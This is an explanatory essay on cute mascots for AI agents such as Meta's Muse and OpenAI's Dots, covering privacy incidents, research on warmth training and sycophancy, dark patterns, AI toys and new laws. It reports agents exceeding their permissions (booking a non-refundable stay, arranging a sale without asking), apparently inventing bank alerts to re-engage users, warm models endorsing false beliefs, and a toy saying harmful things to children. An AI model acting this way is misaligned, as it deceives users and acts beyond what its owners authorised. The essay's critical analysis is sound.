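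Another employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added "BTW, two bank updates" and gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees reported messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. According to Constantin, one said Muse had offered to contact the seller of a coffee table in what was "not my conversation".

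A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that Muse seemed to be inventing such messages. The agent had built-in prompts to engage users between sessions, and it apparently made things up in response. He said the inventions tended to be about the most uncomfortable subjects, such as money and security. If he was right, a feature meant to bring users back to the app was causing some of the false alarms.

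Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, made up by the AI, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations but doesn't say who confirmed them.

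Meta says it runs each user's agent on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. If that separation works, one customer's balance shouldn't reach another customer, which makes Meta's explanation more plausible. But the separation could have failed, so Meta's description of its design doesn't rule out a leak. Records of what the agent had read before it wrote about the balances would be better evidence.

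Invented balances would still be a fault, even though they would not expose anyone's bank account. A figure given to the cent looks as if it came from a bank, so a user with a Capital One account might believe it and overspend.

### What users had agreed to

Roberts also said that Muse can reach other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. According to Ma, Meta added that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that Mac users have to click to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm on a settings screen. The statement about Android conflicts with the account of the employee who found the access switched on by default. Meta also told Ma that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain the discrepancy. However, Reuters' tests suggested that the access to Signal could affect other people.

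Even a user who clicks twice to consent may not understand what they are allowing. Someone might let Muse read notifications so that it can mention a delayed parcel, without realising that these include private messages from a relative. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT users who want it to read Apple's Messages app have to install a plugin for that purpose and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. This access is broad, but it is at least obvious that the user is giving access to Messages.

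The sister who wrote on Signal had no say. A critic of the ChatGPT plugin similarly complained to Fortune that if he used it, the people he messages would never know that a third party was inside the app.

Criminals can also hide instructions in a web page or an email and trick an agent into following them, an attack called prompt injection. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told Fortune (2025) that an agent's access to people's messages "is an attack vector". By that argument, the access is risky even if the agent never mentions anything it reads.

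Muse may also have acted without permission. Constantin reports that one employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without asking. In September a user, Matt Robb, posted screenshots of Muse selling something for him on Facebook Marketplace. It agreed on a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, all before he realised anyone was coming. Meta was still investigating when Sood (2026) described the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what their agent does, so users have good reason to check what they have authorised.

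### Jolly's part in this

The Muse case shows that an agent with a smiling, fuzzy mascot can expose private messages and alarm its users. It doesn't show that Jolly persuaded anyone to grant access. If the notification permission was on by default, as the employee said, Muse would have had it without a charming character. Meta also promoted the agent heavily to more than 3.6 billion people on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which could account for much of its success. Paul reports more than 10 million downloads, and about a quarter of the people who set up an account come back each day.

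Jolly didn't stop Meta's employees from complaining either, but they had a group for reporting faults and probably knew more than most people about how agents fail. A member of the public who received a strange bank balance might laugh it off or not know where to report it. The experiment suggested earlier, in which new users get either a cute character or a plain symbol, could also count how many in each group report strange messages or revoke a permission.

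Some organisations have decided not to leave agents' access up to users. According to Ma, JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. In November Montana's attorney general opened a multistate privacy investigation of Muse and gave Meta 30 days to respond, as 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* reports. In the week of Paul's report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

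## Friendly speech and the accuracy of answers

Some of an agent's mistakes may come from the way its developers taught it to talk. Changing Jolly's picture wouldn't affect Muse's answers, but training the model behind Muse to sound friendlier could. Training adjusts numbers inside the model that affect everything it writes, so training meant to change only its tone can also change its factual claims.

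Most research on friendly speech and accuracy concerns warmth, which is related to cuteness but distinct from it. A kindly old doctor, for example, can be warm without being cute. Cute characters tend to seem warm, so a company that wants its agent to talk the way its mascot looks will probably make it warmer. That makes the findings on warmth relevant to characters like Jolly, but they don't show how jokes or baby talk would affect accuracy.

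### Five models trained to be warmer

The best-known evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a University of Oxford study published in *Nature*. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. The new replies used more empathy, informal language and reassurance.

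The researchers then trained five models to imitate these replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score that compares how well a text fits after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

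The tests had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. The researchers compared a sample of its marks with human ones.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points, or about seven more wrong answers in every hundred. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* both give a range of 10 to 30 points. That is well above the average for plain questions, so it presumably describes the worst combinations of model, task and message.

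One example the university gives is the question of whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believed he had escaped.

### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

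In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Both kinds of model made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse a false belief. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts.

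People could easily send an agent requests that combine a false belief with an emotion. Someone might write that they are exhausted and fairly sure they have already paid the rent, when they haven't. If the agent comforts them by agreeing, they could end up with a late fee, although the study tested factual questions, not errands like this.

### Ruling out other causes

Extra training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks and found little general damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a mathematics test and a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, though Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

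Answer length explained very little of the gap in errors. The warm models gave shorter answers (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. But after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

In the most convincing check, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So training on these conversations did not by itself make the three models less accurate. The comparison isn't perfect, because being direct or concise might itself improve accuracy.

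Finally, the researchers instructed the original versions of the same three models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but when users stated false beliefs it still dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A company can therefore run into this problem without retraining a model.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the effect. People often soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings, and models learn from what people write. People who rate a model's answers during training may also reward a pleasant answer over a correct one.

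All five models date from 2024, and nobody has published the same test on the models behind Muse or Dots. Companies can also use more elaborate training that rewards both warmth and accuracy.

### A challenge to the Oxford result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the Oxford study lacked an important comparison with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on either the original replies or warm rewrites.

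Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama lost 14 points in mathematics and 9 on common misconceptions after training on the original replies. The warm version gained 2 points in mathematics and also lost 9 on misconceptions. Shi and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the tests, which were mostly single questions.

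The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Ibrahim's study trained cold versions of only the three largest of its five models, while Shi's models were all about the size of Llama-8b, the only one of Ibrahim's five that lost general knowledge. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any extra training, which would make a separate effect of warmth hard to see.

The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, whereas the Oxford models had to write out their answers. On trivia, where Shi's models also wrote out their answers, Llama's score fell 6 points after warm training and only 2 after neutral training. Qwen's fell 9 and 5 points. DeepSeek's fell more after neutral training (14 points) than after warm training (5 points).

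Shi and colleagues then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Training on warm versions of these hardly changed scores on trivia and misconceptions. But scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

All three models scored higher on honesty when the tone of the training examples suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm where users were likely to be wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Qwen, for instance, scored 51% with varied tones and 22% with constant warmth. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the loss came from warmth. The results do suggest that an agent could comfort a user about a bad day and still be more direct about an error in an invoice.

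Emotional messages didn't always make Shi's models more agreeable, either. When the researchers added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, honesty scores rose in all six versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. The original Llama's medical reasoning score dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. An upset user can therefore get a bad answer from a model that is too cautious, as well as from one that is too eager to please.

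Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, but the loss depends on the model, the training examples and the kind of question. Shi's results give good reason to doubt that the Oxford figures apply to every friendly assistant. They are not strong evidence that warmth is harmless in large models, because Shi and colleagues did not retrain any.

### What users make of a warm chatbot

A less accurate model does more harm if people also trust it more. Kadambi and colleagues found that people trusted a warmer chatbot slightly more, which suggests that this could happen. Their 115 participants each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Participants also rated the warmest version 0.4 points more competent than the coldest on a seven-point scale.

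If a company trained its model to be warmer and this had the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, users might trust the model slightly more just as it became less reliable. This inference combines two separate experiments, though. Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and they changed its manner with instructions, not training.

Fifty-seven of the participants used chatbots that varied in empathy. Being better at working out what the user was feeling, which psychologists call cognitive empathy, raised trust in the chatbot by about half a point. Seeming to share the user's feelings, which they call affective empathy, made the chatbot seem about half a point more human but had no clear effect on trust. An agent that notices a user is in a hurry may therefore gain more trust than one that says it feels stressed too.

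Most of these gains came from raising warmth from the lowest level to medium, and going from medium to maximum added almost nothing to trust. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) found something similar when 150 people planned a trip with an assistant. The version with a moderately strong personality did best on trust, perceived intelligence and likeability. A company may therefore gain little from making an agent as friendly as possible.

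Kadambi and colleagues also say that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human. However, the interaction between warmth and competence on that measure was not significant (p = 0.154), so the pattern may be due to chance.

### More human, but not more trusted

Making a chatbot more human-like doesn't necessarily make people trust it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food.

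In the first experiment, 1,100 people explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (about 23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul.

The second experiment involved 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two sets of features. One made the chatbot more casual, with slang, emoji, a human name and varying reply times. The other made it more sociable, with warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

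With both sets, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plain version, but not more intelligent or competent. They then played a trust game with real incentives, deciding how many of 100 points to hand to the AI. On average, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the plainest, and the Bayes factors favoured "no difference" by between 12 and 35 to one. They did send more messages to the human-like version.

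The averages hide some differences between countries. Brazilians said they trusted the human-like chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In Japan, the casual features without the extra sociability had the opposite effect, and people also saw the chatbot less as a friend. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a machine's human touches seem inauthentic. The national results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version, but they don't support the idea that Japan's many mascots make its people easy to win over with chatty software.

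Handing over points after a pleasant chat about food is also very different from giving an assistant access to an inbox. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for medical or financial advice.

### Kawaii voices and childlike wording

The emoji and slang in that experiment are fairly close to cute speech, but the researchers changed them along with the chatbot's name and timing, so their separate effect is unknown. Research on cute wording is scarce. Only one of the 69 studies that Wang and Seaborn reviewed used written text to convey kawaii, while eight used sound.

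Katie Seaborn, a researcher in Tokyo, has done much of the work on kawaii voices. In *Can Voice Assistants Sound Cute?*, Seaborn, Nam and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate Japanese computer voices. Kawaii ratings were related to whether a voice sounded girlish or ambiguous in gender, and to how fluent and how artificial it was. In *Kawaii Game Vocalics*, Seaborn, Nam and Rogers (2023) did the same with 157 people in Japan and the voices of 18 game characters. Feminine-sounding voices averaged 3.8 out of 5 for kawaii, compared with 3.0 for masculine ones. Teenage-sounding voices scored higher than babyish ones (3.8 against 3.4), so a cute voice doesn't have to sound like an infant's.

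In *Super Kawaii Vocalics*, Mandai, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) then tried to make computer and game voices cuter by altering their pitch and their formants, the resonances that depend partly on the length of a speaker's vocal tract. Across several studies with 512 people in total, they found "sweet spots" at which some voices sounded more kawaii. The method worked only for certain voices and only up to a point, and some voices may already have been about as cute as they could get.

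Adults make a similar change when they put on a cute voice, as in *aegyo*, the Korean term for playful cuteness. AIP Publishing's *What Makes ‘Aegyo’ Speech So Cute?* (2026) describes recordings by Ji-eun Kim and Volker Dellwo in which speakers aged 25 to 31 raised their formants when they used aegyo, as if their vocal tracts had become shorter. Dellwo says this makes them sound smaller and younger. It is still unclear whether it also makes listeners protective.

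None of these studies measured whether a cute voice affects the accuracy of an assistant's answers. In many assistants, the voice can't affect accuracy because the model finishes writing the answer before other software reads it aloud. A higher pitch might still make listeners check the answer less carefully.

Childlike wording may affect the accuracy of answers because the model has to produce it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned an invented word, "kidmode", for answers suitable for children. When researchers asked the model for synonyms, it listed "childlike" and "innocent", but also "simplistic" and "naive". A model that associates a childlike style with naivety might leave out important details or accept a doubtful claim too readily. However, these lists show only how the model describes the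 style, not how well it answers questions in it.

No study seems to have measured how cute wording alone, such as baby talk or emoji, affects accuracy. It could do less harm than warmth, because a model can joke without reassuring the user, or more harm if childlike language leads the model to imitate a child's knowledge.

### How to be playful and still disagree

Playfulness is a way of speaking, and it doesn't require an assistant to agree with a false claim. A solemn assistant could agree with one just as easily. If a user writes that the Earth is flat, a cartoon frog can reply, "Nope, it's a big round ball, and I've hopped on most of it!" The hopping is obviously fiction, and the correction is as clear as an encyclopedia's.

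The difficulty is that a model may have learned to associate a friendly tone with giving in. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a way to picture this. It treats warmth and compliance with harmful requests as two directions in the model's internal activity, separated by an angle θ. If training moves the model a distance d towards warmth, it also moves it

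d × cos θ

towards compliance. With invented numbers, if cos θ is 0.8, a shift of 10 units towards warmth brings 8 units of compliance. If cos θ is 0.1, it brings only 1.

Training reduced the cosine in all four models, by a lot for a small Llama model but only modestly for Mistral and Qwen. The models became safer even though their language became warmer, but their general knowledge dropped slightly. This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because giving in to a harmful request isn't the same as accepting a false claim. Still, it suggests that developers can partly separate a friendly tone from a habit of saying yes.

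To test a playful character, researchers should start with one model and one set of conversations. They would train one copy of the model on neutral replies and another on playful replies with the same content, which would address Shi's objection. People would rate both copies' replies to confirm that the second copy was more playful. Both copies would then answer the same questions in their own words, with and without emotional remarks from the user. Researchers should reduce each answer to its factual claims before anyone grades it, because a joke might sway the grader.

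Tests for sycophancy should include some cases where the user's stated belief is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to be sycophantic can make it worse at revising its answers when it should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutral copy agrees with 95% of users' true claims and 10% of their false ones, a difference of 85 points. If the playful copy agrees with 95% and 30%, the difference is 65 points, and its tone has come with more sycophancy. A third copy, trained not to give in to users, might agree with 5% of false claims but only 60% of true ones. It would score best if the test counted only false claims, but its difference of 55 points is the worst of the three.

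For an AI agent, some of the claims should be about its own work. For example, the user might say, "You've cancelled my gym membership, haven't you?" after the cancellation had failed. The playful copy's answer could include any number of jokes, provided it said the membership was still active.

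## When a cute character deceives, and what could keep it honest

An agent can answer every question truthfully and still leave its owner with a false idea of how much it can see. Lacey and Caudwell, two researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, think cute home robots have this effect by design. In 2019 they argued that the robots' cuteness is a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they did not intend or that work against their interests. A more familiar example is a shop's website that adds insurance to every order unless the customer finds and unticks a box.

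### Is cuteness a dark pattern?

Lacey and Caudwell gave three reasons: cuteness favours short-term gains over long-term decisions, takes away some of the user's conscious choice, and produces an emotional response that serves data collection. They were writing about home robots, which, according to The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming*, recognise the faces and voices of family and friends, tell jokes and learn from each interaction. Their argument may not apply to AI mascots, which are usually pictures on a screen and often optional.

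An AI agent offers quick rewards in return for lasting access. Connecting a mailbox takes a minute and saves work the same afternoon, but the agent can read the mail until its owner remembers to disconnect it. This would still be true if Jolly were replaced with a grey square, but cuteness might make people more reluctant to give the agent up. In Samoa News' *AI agents with friendly faces and adorable bodies can distract you* (2026), a group of technology scholars argue that attachment makes an agent harder to give up. That is plausible, but they offer no figures comparing how long people keep cute and plain agents.

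The claim about conscious choice has some experimental support. The students in Gorn's experiment went on favouring the baby-faced boss when they were too busy to correct their first impression. Someone who picks a frog in a beret has chosen a decoration, and may not have considered how it will affect them when the frog asks to read their calendar, though the companies could argue that the choice was conscious. Choosing could strengthen the effect, if the branding consultant Allen Adamson is right that people accept things they have named.

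Data collection is the weakest of the three reasons in the case of Muse and Dots, because both companies can earn money from them in other ways and the agents need account access to do their work. The scholars in Samoa News point out that this access still gives a company much richer data than an ordinary chatbot would. Their best example is a start-up's app called Pickle, whose character is a floating purple animal with big eyes. In its promotional material, the start-up openly presents affection as a way to get people to reveal more, claiming that they share more with "something alive you grew attached to".

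Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham (2024), in *When it's Cute but also Dark*, found cuteness throughout the farming game *FarmVille 3* and proposed that it may be an effective dark pattern. They analysed the game's design and business history, which can show what its makers stood to gain but not how the cuteness affected players.

An experiment could separate a dark pattern from harmless reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people set up an agent with a plain symbol and 1,000 set up the same agent with a mascot. In the first group 500 people connect their email, compared with 600 in the second. Those who connected then read an accurate list of what the agent can now see and do. If 50 people in the first group and 130 in the second disconnect, the mascot has led 20 more people to a choice they stand by and 80 more to one they regret, which looks like a dark pattern. If only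 70 in the second group disconnect, 80 more people stand by their choice and 20 more regret it, so the mascot has mostly helped people who were too timid. The people who refused to connect should read the list too, since some of them may have been too cautious.

### Everybody knows it's a cartoon

Defenders of the mascots have a good reply to these criticisms. Adults know that a fuzzy toy isn't really running their errands, and excessive fear can do harm too. Every interface also has some tone, even Apple's grey Siri, so a company that drops its mascot still influences its users.

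The point about fear is right, but a mascot calms people whether or not their agent is reliable, so it can't produce calibrated trust by itself. The point about tone shows that no design is neutral, but it doesn't show that every tone suits every moment equally well. For example, a bank can decorate its branches however it likes, but many countries still require it to state a loan's interest rate in a standard form.

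The philosopher Tom Roberts agrees that people know a cartoon is a cartoon, but thinks they can still be misled. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue that people who talk with an AI are engaging in make-believe, treating it as having a life of its own. They need not be deluded, any more than people who cry at a film are. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* adds that people may be relaxed about chatbots because they are used to responding to fiction. Unlike a film, a chatbot can adapt its character to each user.

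*Cute AI mascots* reports Roberts's warning that such characters may persuade people of things that are "false, unjustified, or unethical". This could happen, for example, when an assistant mixes fiction and fact in the same voice. If a dot writes that it dashed over to the airline and found a seat for $240, the dashing is pretence, but the user will rely on the price. Readers of a novel seldom have to separate fact from fiction before spending money. Roberts's argument is philosophical, so it can explain how a character might persuade people of falsehoods, but not how often this happens.

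Krueger and Roberts are especially interested in what people imagine an artificial agent is doing when they aren't looking at it. It does no harm if a Tamagotchi's owner wrongly imagines it sulking in a drawer. But picturing Jolly taking a nap is a mistake that matters, because Muse can keep reading email and filling in forms after its owner closes the app.

In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher accepts that the fiction is useful but wants developers to make clear to users that an agent is a fictional individual. Within the fiction, the agent is responsible for what it does, but in reality it can't be held to account. If a cheerful cloud mascot apologises for booking the wrong hotel, the apology is part of the fiction, and any refund has to come from a company or a person.

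### Four levels of deception

At a conference workshop in April 2026, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani proposed a way to grade how far a machine is falsely presented as a person. Their paper, *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, examines three qualities that a system's design or words can imply. Humanlikeness is a resemblance to people in looks or behaviour, agency is the independent pursuit of goals, and selfhood is a lasting identity with feelings and beliefs. Each builds on the one before.

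| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where Babel and colleagues might allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | "Beep. Boop." | Vacuum cleaners and delivery robots |
| 1 | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I'm just a machine" | Most applications |
| 2 | Humanlikeness and agency | "I'll think about it" | Where there is a strong reason, such as exercise coaching |
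| 3 | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I love our chats" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

A machine can move between levels without any change to its body. A silent robot vacuum cleaner is at level 0, but if its makers program it to say "I love to vacuum!" it moves to level 3. If it then added that it is a robot and can't really love anything, it would drop to level 1.

Babel and colleagues discuss an experiment that suggests why companies might be tempted by the higher levels. NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to influence people who were guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version it told them what its computer vision system had counted. In another it said it would be happy if they used its guess. This emotional appeal was significantly more persuasive, although it gave no evidence that the guess was right.

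Under this scheme, the level of Muse or Dots depends mostly on what the agent says. Jolly's face and friendly wave are human-like features, so Jolly starts at level 1 if it is open about being a machine. An agent that told its owner it had missed her would be at level 3. Since users can choose how Muse communicates, two people with identical-looking Jollies could have agents at different levels.

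The framework is worse at detecting the deception that Lacey and Caudwell worry about. It grades how much a character claims to be like a person, but a mascot can claim very little and still mislead by looking harmless. A mute, smiling cloud may score low and still leave its owner unaware that the agent can read her messages. Even "I'm just a machine", the framework's example of honesty at level 1, could reassure somebody who assumes that machines don't act on their own.

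Babel and colleagues are also inconsistent about intention. They define deception as a deliberate act, yet they count human-like design as deceptive even when designers did not intend to deceive. For users, the effect matters more than the intention, because a false belief about what an agent can access is just as risky when nobody planned it.

### Children

The argument that everybody recognises a cartoon is much weaker for young children. Babel and colleagues call this the "Santa Claus AI" problem. A reading tutor may help a child practise by telling her that it learns a lot when she reads to it, but somebody eventually has to explain that the tutor isn't a person.

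On 30 September 2026, the day after OpenAI introduced Dots, the campaign group Fairplay objected to both Dots and Jolly. Its executive director, Josh Golin, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and state attorneys general to investigate whether the companies were "deliberately trying to get kids hooked on AI agents" (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*).

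Personal dots are officially for adults, and Meta describes Muse as a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*. Golin's accusation is about intent, and a toylike design is weak evidence of intent because plenty of adults buy plush toys. But the design may attract children whatever the companies intended, just as Pipo-kun does. Campaigners told TechRadar that they were particularly worried about the Muse Charm, a planned keychain version of the agent, because it looks like a toy and Muse's microphones are always on. An age limit in the terms of service will do little if a child can pick up a parent's Charm and talk to it.

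Other companies do sell AI to children, inside dolls, robots and stuffed animals. In November 2025 Fairplay published an advisory titled "AI Toys are NOT safe for kids", which more than 150 experts and groups endorsed. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz, who runs Fairplay's programme for young children, said it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm". The following month Mattel, the maker of Barbie, delayed the first toy from its partnership with OpenAI, and Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) urged it to make the delay permanent. In March 2026 two US senators asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing AI toys deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026),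 from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

The campaign grew before Christmas 2026. On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show they are safe. Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, reports that they had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, many with "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18 in the same listing. They also found that a plush bunny for children aged three and over connected to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13.

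The bunny suggested that a child could consent to sexual touching when the British group Alliance 4 Children tested it. Amazon removed the listing, but the group found the toy back on sale from another seller 48 hours later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed that listing too. Mortimer's *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026) reports that 52 British members of parliament and peers called for AI toys to come off the shelves. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. By 3 December, consumer advocates in the United States were urging states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

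The campaigners' tests show that some AI toys can say dangerous things to a child, but not how often this happens in ordinary play, because testers deliberately try to provoke such answers. The cuteness itself isn't at fault, since an ordinary teddy bear is just as cute. But parents may leave a small child alone with a teddy bear when they would never leave her alone with a chatbot, and an AI bear's looks don't remind them that there is a chatbot inside.

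A test before sale can also go out of date quickly, because the maker can change the AI inside a toy remotely at any time. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, makes a similar point about cute home robots. The lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises an article in which he says the basic problem with technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it".

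### What the new laws reach

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18. *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026) lists pretending to be human, building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm and sexually explicit conversation. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) also lists pretending to be a friend. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, and a company that breaks the law may also have to shut its chatbot down and destroy data (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

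From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, a company could break it if its frog tells a lonely 14-year-old that it is her best friend. A smile alone probably wouldn't break the law, because the banned features concern how a chatbot behaves. The law also applies only to companion chatbots, and Meta could argue that an agent for errands isn't one. That distinction could be hard to draw. Justin Joseph, the public relations scholar, told Sataua that users may treat an agent with a friendly character "more like a companion or assistant".

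New York will also require companies to check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which must not depend on government identification. The companies must delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. For the products the law covers, this improves on a minimum age that nobody enforces.

In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits. California has also banned toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, starting in January 2027. The ban should cover the plush bunny. The audits could examine whether a mascot attracts children to a product for adults, though nothing in the press accounts suggests that they will have to. Neither state's rules for children do much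 to protect a 40-year-old who misjudges what Muse can read.

The European Union's AI Act does protect adults. As Babel and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The researchers think a system at level 3 of their framework might break both rules.

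A case against a mascot alone would be hard to make under Article 5. A regulator would have to show that the character impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to decide differently than they otherwise would have, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The experiments on cute machines fall far short of proving that about Jolly or Dots. The case would be much easier to make against an agent that pleaded with its owner not to cut off its access to her bank account. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, which could matter for toys.

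Article 50 requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI, but few of these users are unaware of that. Everyone who installs Muse knows it is an AI. A dot could comply with the disclosure rule by saying so in every message, and its owner might still not know that it could see her private conversations.

### Taking the mascot off the permission screen

Since the laws mostly don't restrict cute pictures, much depends on how companies design their products. The simplest remedy is to follow the Tokyo police's rule on summonses and hide the character whenever users are asked to grant account access or approve a payment. A plain screen would then list what the agent will be able to read and do, and who else can see the data. The scholars in Samoa News recommend giving users much the same information in everyday language.

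Plain screens have a weakness too, because people stop noticing them. Anthony Vance, an information systems researcher, said that warnings "just fade away" because people see them so often. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018) describes how he and his colleagues tracked people's brain responses and eye movements in a laboratory over five days, then followed other people's responses to permission warnings on their own devices for three weeks. Small changes in a warning's appearance significantly improved attention. A company that removes its mascot from the permission screen should therefore also vary how the screen looks and show it only when the decision matters.

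Cuteness might help people notice a warning. In *Improving the Effect of Security Warning with a Stimulus of “Kawaii”*, Minakawa and Takada built a security warning with kawaii images because most computer users don't use security warnings as their designers intended. When they tested it on volunteers, it was better than existing warnings at drawing people into understanding the text.

This result seems to conflict with Xiang and Park's finding that a cute virus made a health risk look smaller, but the virus represented the danger itself, while the kawaii warning used a picture to get people to read about a danger described in words. An agent's character could point to the on-screen line about private messages in the same way. Some of the benefit may have come from novelty, which would wear off, and people can understand a warning without heeding it. A company would also have to write the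 warning honestly and avoid undercutting it the way the Pluto-kun film did.

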